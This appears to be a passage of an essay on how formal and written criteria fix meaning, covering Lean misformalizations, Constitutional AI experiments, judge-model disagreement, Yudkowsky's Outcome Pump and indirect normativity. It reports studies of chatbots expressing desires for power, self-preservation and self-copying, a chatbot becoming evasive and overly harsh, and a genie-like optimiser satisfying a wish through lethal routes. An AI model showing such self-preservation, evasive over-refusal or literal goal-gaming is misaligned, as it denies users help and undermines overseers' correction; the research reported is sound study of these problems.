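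*Formal Conjectures* reports that several attempts to state the problem in Lean led to a corrected question. The corrected question requires that *k* is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and that for every prime *p*, at least one value of *f* is not divisible by *p*^(*k* − 2). An expert might have taken such conditions for granted, but in Lean a condition applies only if somebody has written it down.

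### How formal statements go wrong

The Formal Conjectures collection contains 7,559 statements. Of these, 1,642 are open problems, 2,923 are solved problems and 2,994 are supporting statements, such as tests and textbook results. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalizations, which are formal statements that do not faithfully capture the intended mathematics.

The paper divides these errors into six types and groups the types into three levels, according to where the errors arose. In a translation error, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version contains a mistake. An underspecified text is accurate but leaves out a detail. In a source error, the informal text itself does not say what its author intended.

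| Level | Type of error | Corrected cases | What typically happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3.1%) | A misplaced bracket changed what a limit applied to |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35.4%) | The writer overlooked one of Lean's conventions |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48.1%) | The writer dropped a condition or confused "for every" with "there is" |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (7.9%) | The text left out a condition that experts assume |
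| Source | Reporting | 15 (5.2%) | The problem changed as later texts repeated it |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The original was wrong, as in problem 728 |

A semantic error can produce a definition that nothing satisfies. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one in which every coefficient is odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition, not even 1 + *x*. The correction restricts the condition to powers up to the degree.

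In another case, a term in the Mathlib library didn't mean what the problem intended. The problem required pieces that together cover a whole group, and the Lean version used Mathlib's general definition of a partition. Applied to subgroups, this definition only requires that the pieces generate the group. The multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 generate all the integers, because 3 − 2 = 1, but neither set includes 1, 5 or 7.

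Misrepresentation is more like an ordinary mistranslation. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and Problem 944 is whether graphs of a certain kind exist. The Lean version fixed the set of points in advance, so the question became whether such a graph exists on every set of points, even a single point.

An assumption that experts leave unstated may matter only in tiny cases. One of the mathematician Ben Green's open problems concerns two sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, each with at least *N*^0.49 members. The question is whether some number from one set plus some number from the other must be composite (greater than 1 and not prime). If *N* is 1, both sets contain only 1, and the only sum is 2, which is prime. Green obviously meant large *N*, and the corrected version includes this condition.

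Two papers state Problem 918 differently. The chromatic number of a graph is the smallest number of colours needed to give joined points different colours. A 1968 paper required certain parts of an infinite graph to have a chromatic number of at most ℵ₀, the smallest infinity. A 1969 paper omitted "at most", so the number had to be exactly ℵ₀. If a part may leave out lines, it can leave out all of them and need only one colour, so no graph can meet the later wording.

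Translation errors make up 252 of the 291 cases, or 87%. The count covers only errors that people have found and fixed, so it may understate the share of source errors. Someone who knows Lean well can spot a misplaced bracket, but noticing that a published problem differs from what its author meant takes knowledge of the field.

The paper also estimates how many faulty statements remain. In a random sample of 100 statements that are not open problems, at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as difficult as the originals, four could not be proved as stated, and three were weaker than they should have been. The sample included many simple tests, so the error rate among open problems could be quite different.

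### Tests and automated proofs

Contributors use test lemmas to catch some of these errors early. A test lemma is a small fact that should hold for any correct version of a definition. For the polynomials, the test lemma could be that all the coefficients of 1 + *x* are odd. Trying to prove this would have exposed the faulty definition at once. The collection has 2,144 tests and 608 basic facts about new definitions, which together make up 36% of all its statements.

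A test lemma checks a definition on a case where people already know the right answer. It cannot help with cases nobody has thought of, but AI provers can search for those themselves. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove or disprove statements across the collection. When people inspect the results, most reveal misformalizations. A prover working on the theorem about *n* − 1 + 1, for instance, would soon disprove it by trying *n* = 0.

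Proof search finds the errors that make a problem easy. If a mistake turns one hard question into another, the prover fails on both, and its failure doesn't reveal the mistake. So a statement that remains unsolved after many attempts is probably not trivial, but it may still misstate the intended problem.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, measured how often an AI system's correct answers fail to address the intended problem. They ran a system based on Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. The system wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language. An automated filter narrowed them down, and experts graded 200.

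Of the 200 solutions, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50, or 79% of the correct solutions, were correct only on a literal reading. Five of the 13 appeared to be new, while the literature already contained solutions to the other eight problems.

A faulty statement is often much easier to satisfy, so faulty statements are over-represented among the problems that a system solves. Most of its solutions can therefore miss the intended question even if most of the problems on the website are well worded. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 70 of the 700 statements are faulty, and that the system solves 70% of these but only 2% of the others. It then produces 49 solutions to faulty statements and about 13 to sound ones, so nearly four in five solutions miss the intended question, although nine in ten statements are sound. A stronger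 system that solved all the faulty problems and a fifth of the others would produce 70 solutions to faulty statements and 126 to sound ones, and the share of misses would fall to 36%.

The missing condition can be very small. Problem 75 also involves chromatic number, as well as independent sets, which are sets of points with no lines between them. The website asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest infinity above ℵ₀, in which some fixed fraction of any *n* points must form an independent set. It should also have required the graph to have exactly ℵ₁ points.

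The system described a graph with more than ℵ₁ points, in which any *n* points include an independent set of at least *n*/4 points. Its proof contained an invalid step, which Feng and colleagues repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute. They also noted that a 1982 paper co-written by Erdős essentially contained the result. The website stated this problem in English, so a missing condition can allow an unintended answer even without a proof assistant.

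### What the checker leaves to people

A statement completely determines which submissions pass only if the versions of Lean and Mathlib are fixed, because a change to the library can alter what the statement means. *Formal Conjectures* therefore publishes snapshots that tie a set of problems to one version of each. A conjecture may be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case neither it nor its negation has a proof. No correct submission is then possible, but the criterion still determines whether any given attempt passes.

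The kernel cannot compare a statement with the question somebody had in mind, because that question is not written in Lean. For problem 124, Bloom made the comparison by going back to the earlier paper. For problem 728, forum participants had to agree on what the question should be. If they had agreed on a different upper bound, Lean would have checked proofs of that version just as strictly.

The arrangement still saves people a great deal of work, because they can rely on an accepted proof without reading it, as long as they understand the statement and the definitions behind it. The statement of problem 728 takes a few lines, while Sothanaphan's explanation of the proof takes several pages and fourteen lemmas.

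When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, a faithful statement may not be enough. If the question is "What is the smallest number with property *P*?", a solver can define its answer as "the smallest number with property *P*" and, provided such a number exists, prove that it is correct. People would want an ordinary numeral instead. *Formal Conjectures* notes that Lean can check whether an answer leads to a valid proof, but not whether it is mathematically meaningful. When the right answer is a formula or a set, somebody has to judge whether it tells them anything new.

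### Statements that existed before the proof

People who write a formal statement after finding a proof may word it, perhaps without noticing, to suit what they can prove. Using a statement that already exists prevents this. In 2026, people announced solutions to several problems whose formal statements were already in the Formal Conjectures collection. One was the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, a formal proof checked against the existing statement confirmed that the conjecture is false.

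The most prominent case is a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for a solution. Its official statement lists four alternatives, A to D, and a proof of any one is enough. A is the claim that a fluid with no outside force acting on it always keeps moving smoothly in unbounded space, and B is the same claim for space that repeats periodically. C and D are the claims that, in those same two settings, no smooth solution exists for some starting motion and some outside force.

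OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in 2026, along with a version in Lean. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version uses the collection's existing statement and changes only technical details such as notation. OpenAI therefore did not write the formal criterion for its own proof, but a statement written before the proof can still contain a misformalization.

*Formal Conjectures* describes the result as announced and the Jacobian counterexample as confirmed. The Clay Institute cannot award the prize before 2028, because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

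A proof of C and D would leave A and B open, because a fluid might always move smoothly when left alone and still break down under a carefully chosen force. The problem would count as solved under the official statement, but mathematicians would still not know whether an undisturbed fluid always moves smoothly.

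## "Do what is best for humanity": a principle applied by a language model

A principle such as "do what's best for humanity" comes without the kind of definition that anyone can look up for Lean's minus sign. When a developer trains an AI system on the principle, the interpreter is usually another language model, a program that learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next word. Whatever that model has in place of definitions of "best" and "humanity" is spread over billions of parameters.

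### From a written principle to a trained system

The method comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

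In a preparatory stage, a model answers provocative requests, criticises its own answers under a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites them. The chatbot learns from the rewritten answers. The main stage then has five steps:

1. The chatbot writes two responses to the same request.
2. A separate feedback model receives the request, both responses and one randomly drawn principle, in the form of a multiple-choice question.
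3. The feedback model gives each response a probability of being the right choice.
4. A preference model learns from many such verdicts to give any response a score.
5. The chatbot writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

In the main stage, the principle's words enter only at step 2, and the feedback model judges each case at step 3. Suppose it gives response A a probability of 0.45 and response B 0.15, with the rest going to other continuations. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25, so the preference model learns to favour A at odds of three to one. Under the same principle, a feedback model that gave B the higher probability would push the chatbot towards B.

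The preference model is trained on requests, responses and verdicts, without the principle itself, so Bai and colleagues describe this stage as distilling a language model's "interpretations" of the principles. People still supplied a few worked examples for the feedback model and 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, but the feedback model made all 182,831 comparisons of harmfulness.

### One principle in nine wordings

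*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single general principle could replace a list of specific ones. The models it used were much weaker than those of 2026, but its design isolates the effect of the text unusually well.

The researchers chose five worrying traits that a chatbot might express: a desire for power, a desire to preserve itself, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. For the specific version, they wrote four principles about each trait. For the general version, they wrote nine wordings of the idea that an AI system should do what is best for humanity, and drew one at random for each comparison.

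Two preference models were then trained on the same questions and pairs of responses, with verdicts from the same feedback model. Only the principles differed, so any systematic difference between the two models must come from the text of the principles. A third preference model was trained using the general principle and 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits.

Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about 1,000 questions, each with a harmless and a risky answer. A model passed a question if it scored the harmless answer higher. The general principle came close to the specific ones on some sets and did slightly worse overall. Its weakest result was on self-identity, where the models preferred the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The text of the specific principles spelled out the distinction between harmless and risky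 answers on this trait. Kundu and colleagues suggested that the trait is more tenuously connected to what is good for humanity.

The general principle did better on ordinary harm. In 500 further comparisons where four crowdworkers had independently agreed which response was less harmful, the preference model trained on the wider questions matched their choices more often than one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm. The nine wordings do not mention insults, crime or dangerous advice, so the feedback model must have supplied much of the distinction between these and harmless talk.

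Kundu and colleagues also trained complete chatbots. Crowdworkers rated the one trained on the general principle and human judgments of helpfulness as nearly as harmless as a chatbot trained on the principles from 2022, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival. Without the helpfulness judgments, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 steps of training. Avoiding questions is hardly best for humanity, but the chatbot probably learned to do it because of how the principle was worded. Four of the nine wordings are about threat, risk or harm and three are about the AI system's own goals or desires, and an evasive answer does well on all seven.

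The wordings were therefore narrower than "do what's best for humanity", and three of them directly concerned the traits in the tests. They were still very short, with about 1,000 characters in total, or 900 to 1,400 bits at the rates Kolmogorov reported for practised readers. Recording an arbitrary set of yes-or-no verdicts on 97,706 comparisons takes 97,706 bits, about seventy times the higher figure. The real verdicts were surely not arbitrary, so the ratio does not measure how much the feedback model contributed, but the text was too short to have encoded each verdict separately.

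Kundu and colleagues also varied the size of the preference model from 6.4 to 175 billion parameters, and the general principle was effective on the nine trait tests only at the largest size. The feedback model, which interprets the principle, stayed the same throughout. The smaller preference models received the same verdicts but failed to learn the pattern in them, so a system can also fail to learn the distinctions that the interpreter draws.

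Kundu and colleagues saw a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the interpretation to AI systems. They expected the interpretation to depend on the culture, language and era of the text a model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that a bias towards the perspectives best represented in that text would be hard to detect before deployment.

### How much current principles leave open

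Anthropic's constitution grew from 2,700 words in 2023 to 23,000 in January 2026, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude AI gets a new constitution embedding safety and ethics*, a summary of a press report. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce artificial training data and rank responses.

Much of the extra text explains reasons and deliberately leaves verdicts to the model, Claude. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) favours "good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures", and it does not define good values as a fixed set of correct ones. Claude should understand its situation well enough to construct any rules Anthropic might have written, and to find the best action where such rules would fail. The few exceptions include a ban on helping with biological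 weapons. Anthropic argued when announcing the document that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. In Kaplow's terms, the constitution is mostly a standard, and the model works out its content during each conversation.

Other developers of AI tools try to leave less to interpretation. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a document of more than 300 lines that defines a single category, harassment. Each rule resolves some borderline case that would otherwise be left open, and the paper concludes that the document, rather than the annotator's prior views, determines the answer. This is plausible for the borderline cases that the document's writers considered, but for others an annotator still has to decide what its words cover.

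### The same text with different models

If a text determined the verdicts, replacing the model that applies it would not change them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues tried this with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests in which two values conflict, and collected responses from models including OpenAI's. Three judge models from different companies then read the complete Model Spec, a request and a response, and decided whether the response complied.

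Over 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. From these rates we can calculate how often two judges would agree if their verdicts were unrelated.

| Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% | 51% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 51% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 54% |

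Fleiss' kappa for the three together was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model provided one. The Model Spec requires factual accuracy. o3 judged the response compliant because nothing in it was false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out two well-established theories sacrifices accuracy. Both judges used the same document, which does not specify whether an omission can be inaccurate. After checking, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from differences in interpretation like this one rather than from oversight.

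The rates would probably be higher for everyday requests, since these requests were built around conflicts. Replacing a judge also changes everything about the interpreter, including the text it was trained on, how its developer trained it further and how well it handles long documents. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because the same model can give different verdicts on the same case.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured that noise in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* by giving six models the same principles and the same pairs of responses. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they favoured the same response about 72% of the time. When one model judged the same cases twice, it agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Changing the model therefore added only about 8 percentage points to the roughly 20% disagreement expected from a single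 model, less than a third of the 28% total. The models were mostly small or fairly old, and a steadier model would produce less noise.

Clifford and colleagues found another gap in lists of principles, which often include no rule for choosing when two principles support different responses. They compared a language model given the whole list with a simple majority vote over the separate principles, and the two methods produced the same choice 73.4% of the time. Discarding weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised the agreement to 78.4%, so with better wording, more of the decision came from the text. They conclude that people should evaluate a constitution and whatever executes it as a single system.

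A text can also be at fault whichever model applies it. Zhang and colleagues found that the judges, by majority, flagged all five tested OpenAI models' responses to 0.7% of requests when the responses were similar and 9.7% when they differed most. Varied responses should make it more likely that at least one complies, so a failure by all five suggests that the rules conflict. For instance, the Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions and to withhold dangerous information. When a researcher asks about a risky subject, answering can violate one rule and refusing can violate the other. This is weaker evidence of how the Model Spec affects training because, as *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) points out, it is unknown which version of the document shaped a given model.

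### The same model with different texts

The reverse experiment keeps the same model but rewords the principle. If the new wording means the same as the old, the verdicts should not change.

For *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, Han and Kim (2026) wrote twelve criteria for how a helper should behave in a support conversation. They worded each criterion in four equivalent ways: as a plain requirement, as a negated sentence, with a condition ("if the client has not asked for advice") and with an exception. Six inexpensive models applied the criteria in English and Korean.

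In English, a model's verdict changed in 12.1% of cases between the plain and negated forms, and in 11.0% between the condition and the exception. In Korean, it changed in 14.1% and 14.9%. One criterion required the helper to end by summarising the conversation, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted one conversation under the plain Korean wording. The negated wording was that the helper does not finish without summarising. Under that wording, the model correctly noted that the helper had summarised, but then applied the rule backwards and reported a violation. A person who read only the model's account of the facts would have missed the error.

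If two equivalent wordings get conflicting verdicts, at least one verdict must be wrong, so such errors can be counted without knowing the right answer. However, Claude drafted all the materials and no person checked them before the experiment, so some pairs may differ in meaning. Random variation also contributes to the conflicts. The errors may become rarer as models improve. On the constructed test cases, Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model that also reasoned before answering, changed its verdict between the plain and negated forms in 3.5% of cases in Korean and never in English, although many of its answers were missing.

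Han and Kim also wrote 36 cases in which the client only hinted at the situation that an exception covers. The exception applied on the intended reading but not on the literal one. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading, depending on the model and the language. A person who writes a criterion for such a system may therefore get either reading, depending on which model applies it.

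In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) found that judge models frequently failed to update their decisions when a criterion was reversed. A simple classifier could also partly predict the verdicts from the criterion alone, without seeing the response. Some verdicts therefore seem to reflect the model's habits more than the criterion or the response being judged.

The text has more influence where a model's habits don't already match it. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models on medical ethics questions under four constitutions. The average score for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, was already 1.89 at baseline on one set of dilemmas, and no constitution changed it much. Scores for respecting patients' autonomy and for justice started lower and changed the most. The experiment can't show whether the constitutions would also have changed the beneficence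 score of a model that started low.

Text used in training can have a lasting effect on a model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on artificial documents discussing a specification, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that learned from identical examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. The examples fit more than one set of values, just as the pupil's sums below 1,000 fit more than one rule, and the documents affected which values a model adopted. The documents contain more than the specification, so the result shows the combined effect of everything in them.

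Researchers can also test a model without showing it the text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes such a test, based on the articles of a constitution. One question is about encouraging households to compost. The right answer is to share real data and let people choose, and a wrong one is to shame them with notices about their neighbours. A model that never trained on this constitution can recognise the manipulation, because the distinction is common knowledge. The designers discard a revised question if even a capable outside model can't answer it without the constitution, so the test favours distinctions that the constitution shares with ordinary morality and may omit those that only its text supplies.

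### Whether the distinctions are human after all

One could accept all these results and still hold that people supply the distinctions. A language model learned the word "harmful" from human writing, and when it separates a threat from a joke, it relies on a difference that many writers had already drawn. On this view, the feedback model is like a large code book compiled from human judgments, and a one-sentence principle refers the chatbot to entries that people wrote.

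The experiments give this argument some support. Models from rival companies agree far more often than they would by chance, as we would expect if they had learned from similar writing. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studied how annotators use the freedom that principles leave them, for instance when two principles conflict. It found that models fine-tuned on people's choices can closely mirror how people use that freedom, and that people often use it arbitrarily. A model that copied them faithfully would therefore be arbitrary too.

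The argument is about where a concept came from. Its human origin explains why models' readings resemble human ones, but does not establish where the concept is now or who can correct it. A model might be trained on millions of descriptions of rooms, some by people like the tenant and some by people like the landlord. Both uses of "tidy" came from people, but that does not determine which one the model will apply, or whether it will apply some mixture that neither person would recognise. Clifford and colleagues found more disagreement between models than within one, although all the models had learned from human writing.

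The concept is now stored in parameters, first those of the feedback model and then those of the preference model and the chatbot. After training, deleting the constitution would not change the chatbot's behaviour unless the chatbot also receives the text when it answers. An overseer therefore has to test the chatbot on cases to learn how it sorts them, because they can't find this out by reading the constitution or the human writing behind it.

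Who can correct the model depends on who can change those parameters. Kripke's community could correct the park warden because she would hear the objection and change how she used the word. The people whose writing taught a model the word "harmful" have no such influence over it. A user can object or reword a request, which may change the next answer but not the parameters. The developer can retrain the model if somebody notices the mistake.

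Bai and colleagues noticed that with too much training, their chatbot became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, and often added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. Every word in those phrases came from human writing, but this had not prevented the fault. People corrected it by comparing individual answers with their own standard.

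An opposing view is that a model comes to draw its own distinctions through further training and generalisation. The preference model that Kundu and colleagues trained on five traits also learned to give lower scores to narcissism and psychopathy, although nobody had given it principles about them. Each stage of training can also add distinctions, since the chatbot learns from a preference model that learned from a feedback model's reading of the text. After several stages, a system may treat two cases differently because of a feature that no person considered. A developer who wants a model to construct its own rules, as Anthropic does, wants the model to supply some of the distinctions.

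This view is right about the immediate cause of a verdict, which depends on the model's parameters and can change when the model does. But a child who has learned "tidy" from forty rooms and applies it to another also generalises beyond her examples, and her parents can still tell her that she is wrong. Similarly, a sorting can belong to the model in that the model produces it, while people keep the authority to call a verdict mistaken. Their ability to use that authority depends on recognising the mistake and removing it by retraining. The result from Li and colleagues suggests that new text can at least influence how a model generalises, if it is introduced early enough in training.

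## A wish to rescue someone from a burning building

People can retrain a language model only if they are still there after its mistake. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a case in which they are not. A man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a small time machine to reset time repeatedly until an outcome he has specified occurs. To him, the outcome just seems to happen, in some way that the laws of physics allow.

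The Pump doesn't understand English, so the man uses its scanners and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photograph of his mother, selects her body, and sets the Pump to favour outcomes in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air and a long way from the centre.

All the Pump does is change the odds. The user gives each outcome a reset probability, and the outcome's final chance is its share of the total weight, where

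*weight = natural probability × (1 − reset probability)*

In Yudkowsky's coin example, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails makes tails 99 times as likely as heads.

The danger of the rescue wish depends on how strongly it favours distance. The table below uses made-up natural probabilities. The Pump always resets if the mother stays inside. Under the plain wish, it never resets if she gets out. Under the distance wish, it keeps the pavement outcome one time in a million and the explosion one time in a hundred.

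| Outcome | Natural chance | "Outside the building" | "As far away as possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| A firefighter brings her to the pavement | 9.99% | 99.9% | 9% |
| An explosion throws her body clear | 0.01% | 0.1% | 91% |

The plain wish nearly always works, although it doesn't mention keeping her alive. Firefighters rescue people far more often than exploding gas mains throw them out of buildings, so the wish doesn't need wording to rule out most of the bad outcomes. But if there is no fire brigade nearby and an ordinary rescue has a natural chance of only 0.001%, she also dies 91% of the time under the plain wish. A careless wish is therefore most dangerous when it asks for something extreme or unlikely.

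### The argument from hidden complexity

The man could try to repair the wish by forbidding outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area. In Yudkowsky's story, the mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He might next forbid falls. Yudkowsky parodies such repairs with a wish that defines "mother" by birth and genes, then rules out explosions, crumbling walls, and a rescue worker bringing out her body after the fire is over.

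His argument can be set out in six steps:

1. The Pump can reach its target by a vast number of routes, including many that the user would never think of.
2. Whether he would accept a route depends on many separate values, which do not reduce to one or two simple ones.
3. He cannot predict which of these values a route will affect.
4. Each clause he adds excludes only the routes it describes.
5. So no short list of clauses makes the wish safe.
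6. So a safe wish has to contain his whole morality.

Yudkowsky supports step 1 with the example of some early biologists who expected that selection for small populations would make animals restrain their breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

Forbidding particular events one by one is an inefficient way to write the wish. The man rejects the plan to blow up the building because he foresees that his mother would die, not because he has a stored rule against blowing up buildings with her inside. The clause "she is alive" replaces many others because it excludes both the explosion and the broken neck.

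But he also cares whether she is badly burned, and whether the rescue leaves her traumatised. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, but would rather avoid it. Yudkowsky asks whether he would accept the death of a convicted murderer, and whether it would matter if his mother had only eighteen months to live. A list of values doesn't answer such questions unless it also specifies how to trade one value against another, and a list of twenty values has 190 pairs that might conflict.

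Yudkowsky expects the list to be very long but finite. A brain is finite, so some finite message describes every judgment its owner would make. He supports the claim about length with a series of examples, but nobody has measured it. As with "tidy", failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

Even if steps 1 to 5 are right, they cover only one kind of text, a list of clauses. Step 6 also depends on an interpreter like the Pump, which has almost no knowledge of what people value. A firefighter needs only "Get my mother out of that building!", because she would never think of blowing the building up.

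Yudkowsky writes that if a genie shares all of the wisher's standards of judgment, the wisher can safely say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", or even say nothing. So his argument is compatible with a short criterion that gets most of its content from outside its own text.

### Pointing to a person's judgment

A text can get that content by referring to someone who has it. The instruction "Do what I would approve of on reflection" doesn't mention burns or dogs, but it covers both if the reference succeeds.

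The Outcome Pump already has a crude version of this, an Emergency Regret Button. The Pump is almost certain to reset if the user presses it, which should exclude any outcome he hates enough to press the button. In the story, a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it. An outcome he would not approve of can avoid a reset by preventing the press. A criterion that refers to a person's judgment therefore has to pick out the judgment itself, because a physical sign of that judgment can fail to match it.

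This approach is called indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as an attempt to specify an AI system's values indirectly, for example by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. *Indirect decision theory* gives a one-line version, in which *U(w)* is the value of a possible world *w*:

*U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection*

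The line defines *U* without giving a practical way to calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares such definitions to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to state but very hard to work out.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make the idea precise enough for a computer. His definition has two main parts. *H* is a mathematical model of one person's brain, identified by searching for one that fits data from brain scans. *T* is an idealised computer with unlimited computing power. The modelled person uses the computer for as long as they need to work out what matters, then outputs a number. The AI system's goal is to make this number as large as possible.

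The AI system only has to reason about what the result of this process would be. Nobody has to run it, just as nobody has to count the primes to define how many there are. The number can still depend on events in the real world, because the modelled person could simulate a world like ours, watch what the AI system does there, and output a high number if they approve. In *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* (2012), a LessWrong discussion of the proposal, Christiano expected the person to start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with.

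He did not think this solved the problem of controlling AI, and he advised against running a system with such a goal. He claimed that, as far as he knew, no earlier precise goal was free of obviously terrible consequences.

The formal definition includes the speaker's brain data, whereas the phrase "what I would approve of" is short because it leaves those data in the speaker's head. Even at one bit for each of the brain's roughly hundred trillion connections, the data would take about 12 terabytes. A reader who can go and find the person needs only 33 bits to pick out one of the eight billion people alive today.

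An objection in the LessWrong discussion shows that a text can refer to the right person and still be useless. Suppose the definition replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a string that is easy to compute from the data but practically impossible to reverse. (By the counting argument, the hash has to be long enough to distinguish these data from all other plausible brain data.) The reader would then have to search every possible set of data for the one that matches. The definition still fixes the same *U*, so torture is still just as bad according to *U*. But an AI system that cannot reverse the hash cannot learn this from the definition.

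Even the original data might be too hard for an early system to interpret. Christiano hoped the system could use the models people already have of one another, or ask people directly. The critic doubted this would work, because the system would first need a usable model of a human being, and nobody could formally define "torture" for it.

### What the person has to supply

The phrase "what I would approve of on reflection" must specify a person, a process of reflection and a result, and the choice of each can change the verdicts. The choice of person is the most obvious example, since the tenant and the landlord might still disagree about the bin after a century of thought. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any model of a brain will be imperfect. Small errors could matter a great deal after centuries of simulated reflection.

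The process of deciding can also distort the result. One participant in the LessWrong discussion imagined kidnapping someone and making them spend the rest of their life deciding whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. After ten years, the prisoner might give the wrong answer out of spite. A person with unlimited computing power would not be stuck in a bare cell, but they would face temptations, and another worry was that they would put off the work indefinitely.

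The word "I" raises a further objection. If the man's values are partly selfish, the model of him may answer that the AI system should serve the model instead of him. That answer would faithfully express the copied values, but the man would get nothing from it.

The man has memories, feelings and habits of thought that produce verdicts when he considers a case, so, given these objections, it is misleading to say that all the verdicts are stored in his head. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* suggests that people's basic norms leave most of their moral views open, and that their surroundings, especially competition for status, strongly influence which views they form. If so, the same man would reach different verdicts under different conditions of reflection. Whoever chooses those conditions supplies some of the distinctions, and has to say which conditions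 are good without already knowing the right answers, the same difficulty that arose with the park warden.

Some researchers would prefer to specify the values directly. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano's proposal formalises only handing the problem to simulated people, who then have to do all the hard work. It proposes instead to identify how humans make decisions, improve that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to the AI system.

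That requires knowing what to look for in a brain. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that there is no satisfactory definition of human values and that the standard concept of preference is not enough. He proposes treating values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, a reinforcement learning term for estimates of expected reward. A working definition of this kind would allow a shorter reference to a person's values, but the values themselves would still have to come from the person.

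### Whether language models changed the argument

A language model seems to offer an easier way to refer to human judgment, because anyone can ask it a question. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 had weakened the older argument that values are hard to specify. He was addressing Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI.

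Barnett's claim was about what they called value identification, "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". He did not accuse them of predicting that AI systems would fail to understand human values. Value identification takes more than a system that understands values, because such a system might lie or stay silent, so people need a function they can consult.

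GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to moral questions and usually did what people intended, even when that differed from what they literally said. Barnett thought it was probably on the way to an adequate solution, meaning one about as good as human judgment. He expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as the function.

To show that MIRI had thought this would be hard, Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Soares about the cartoon *Fantasia*. In the cartoon, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about, which is a failure to specify the goal. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

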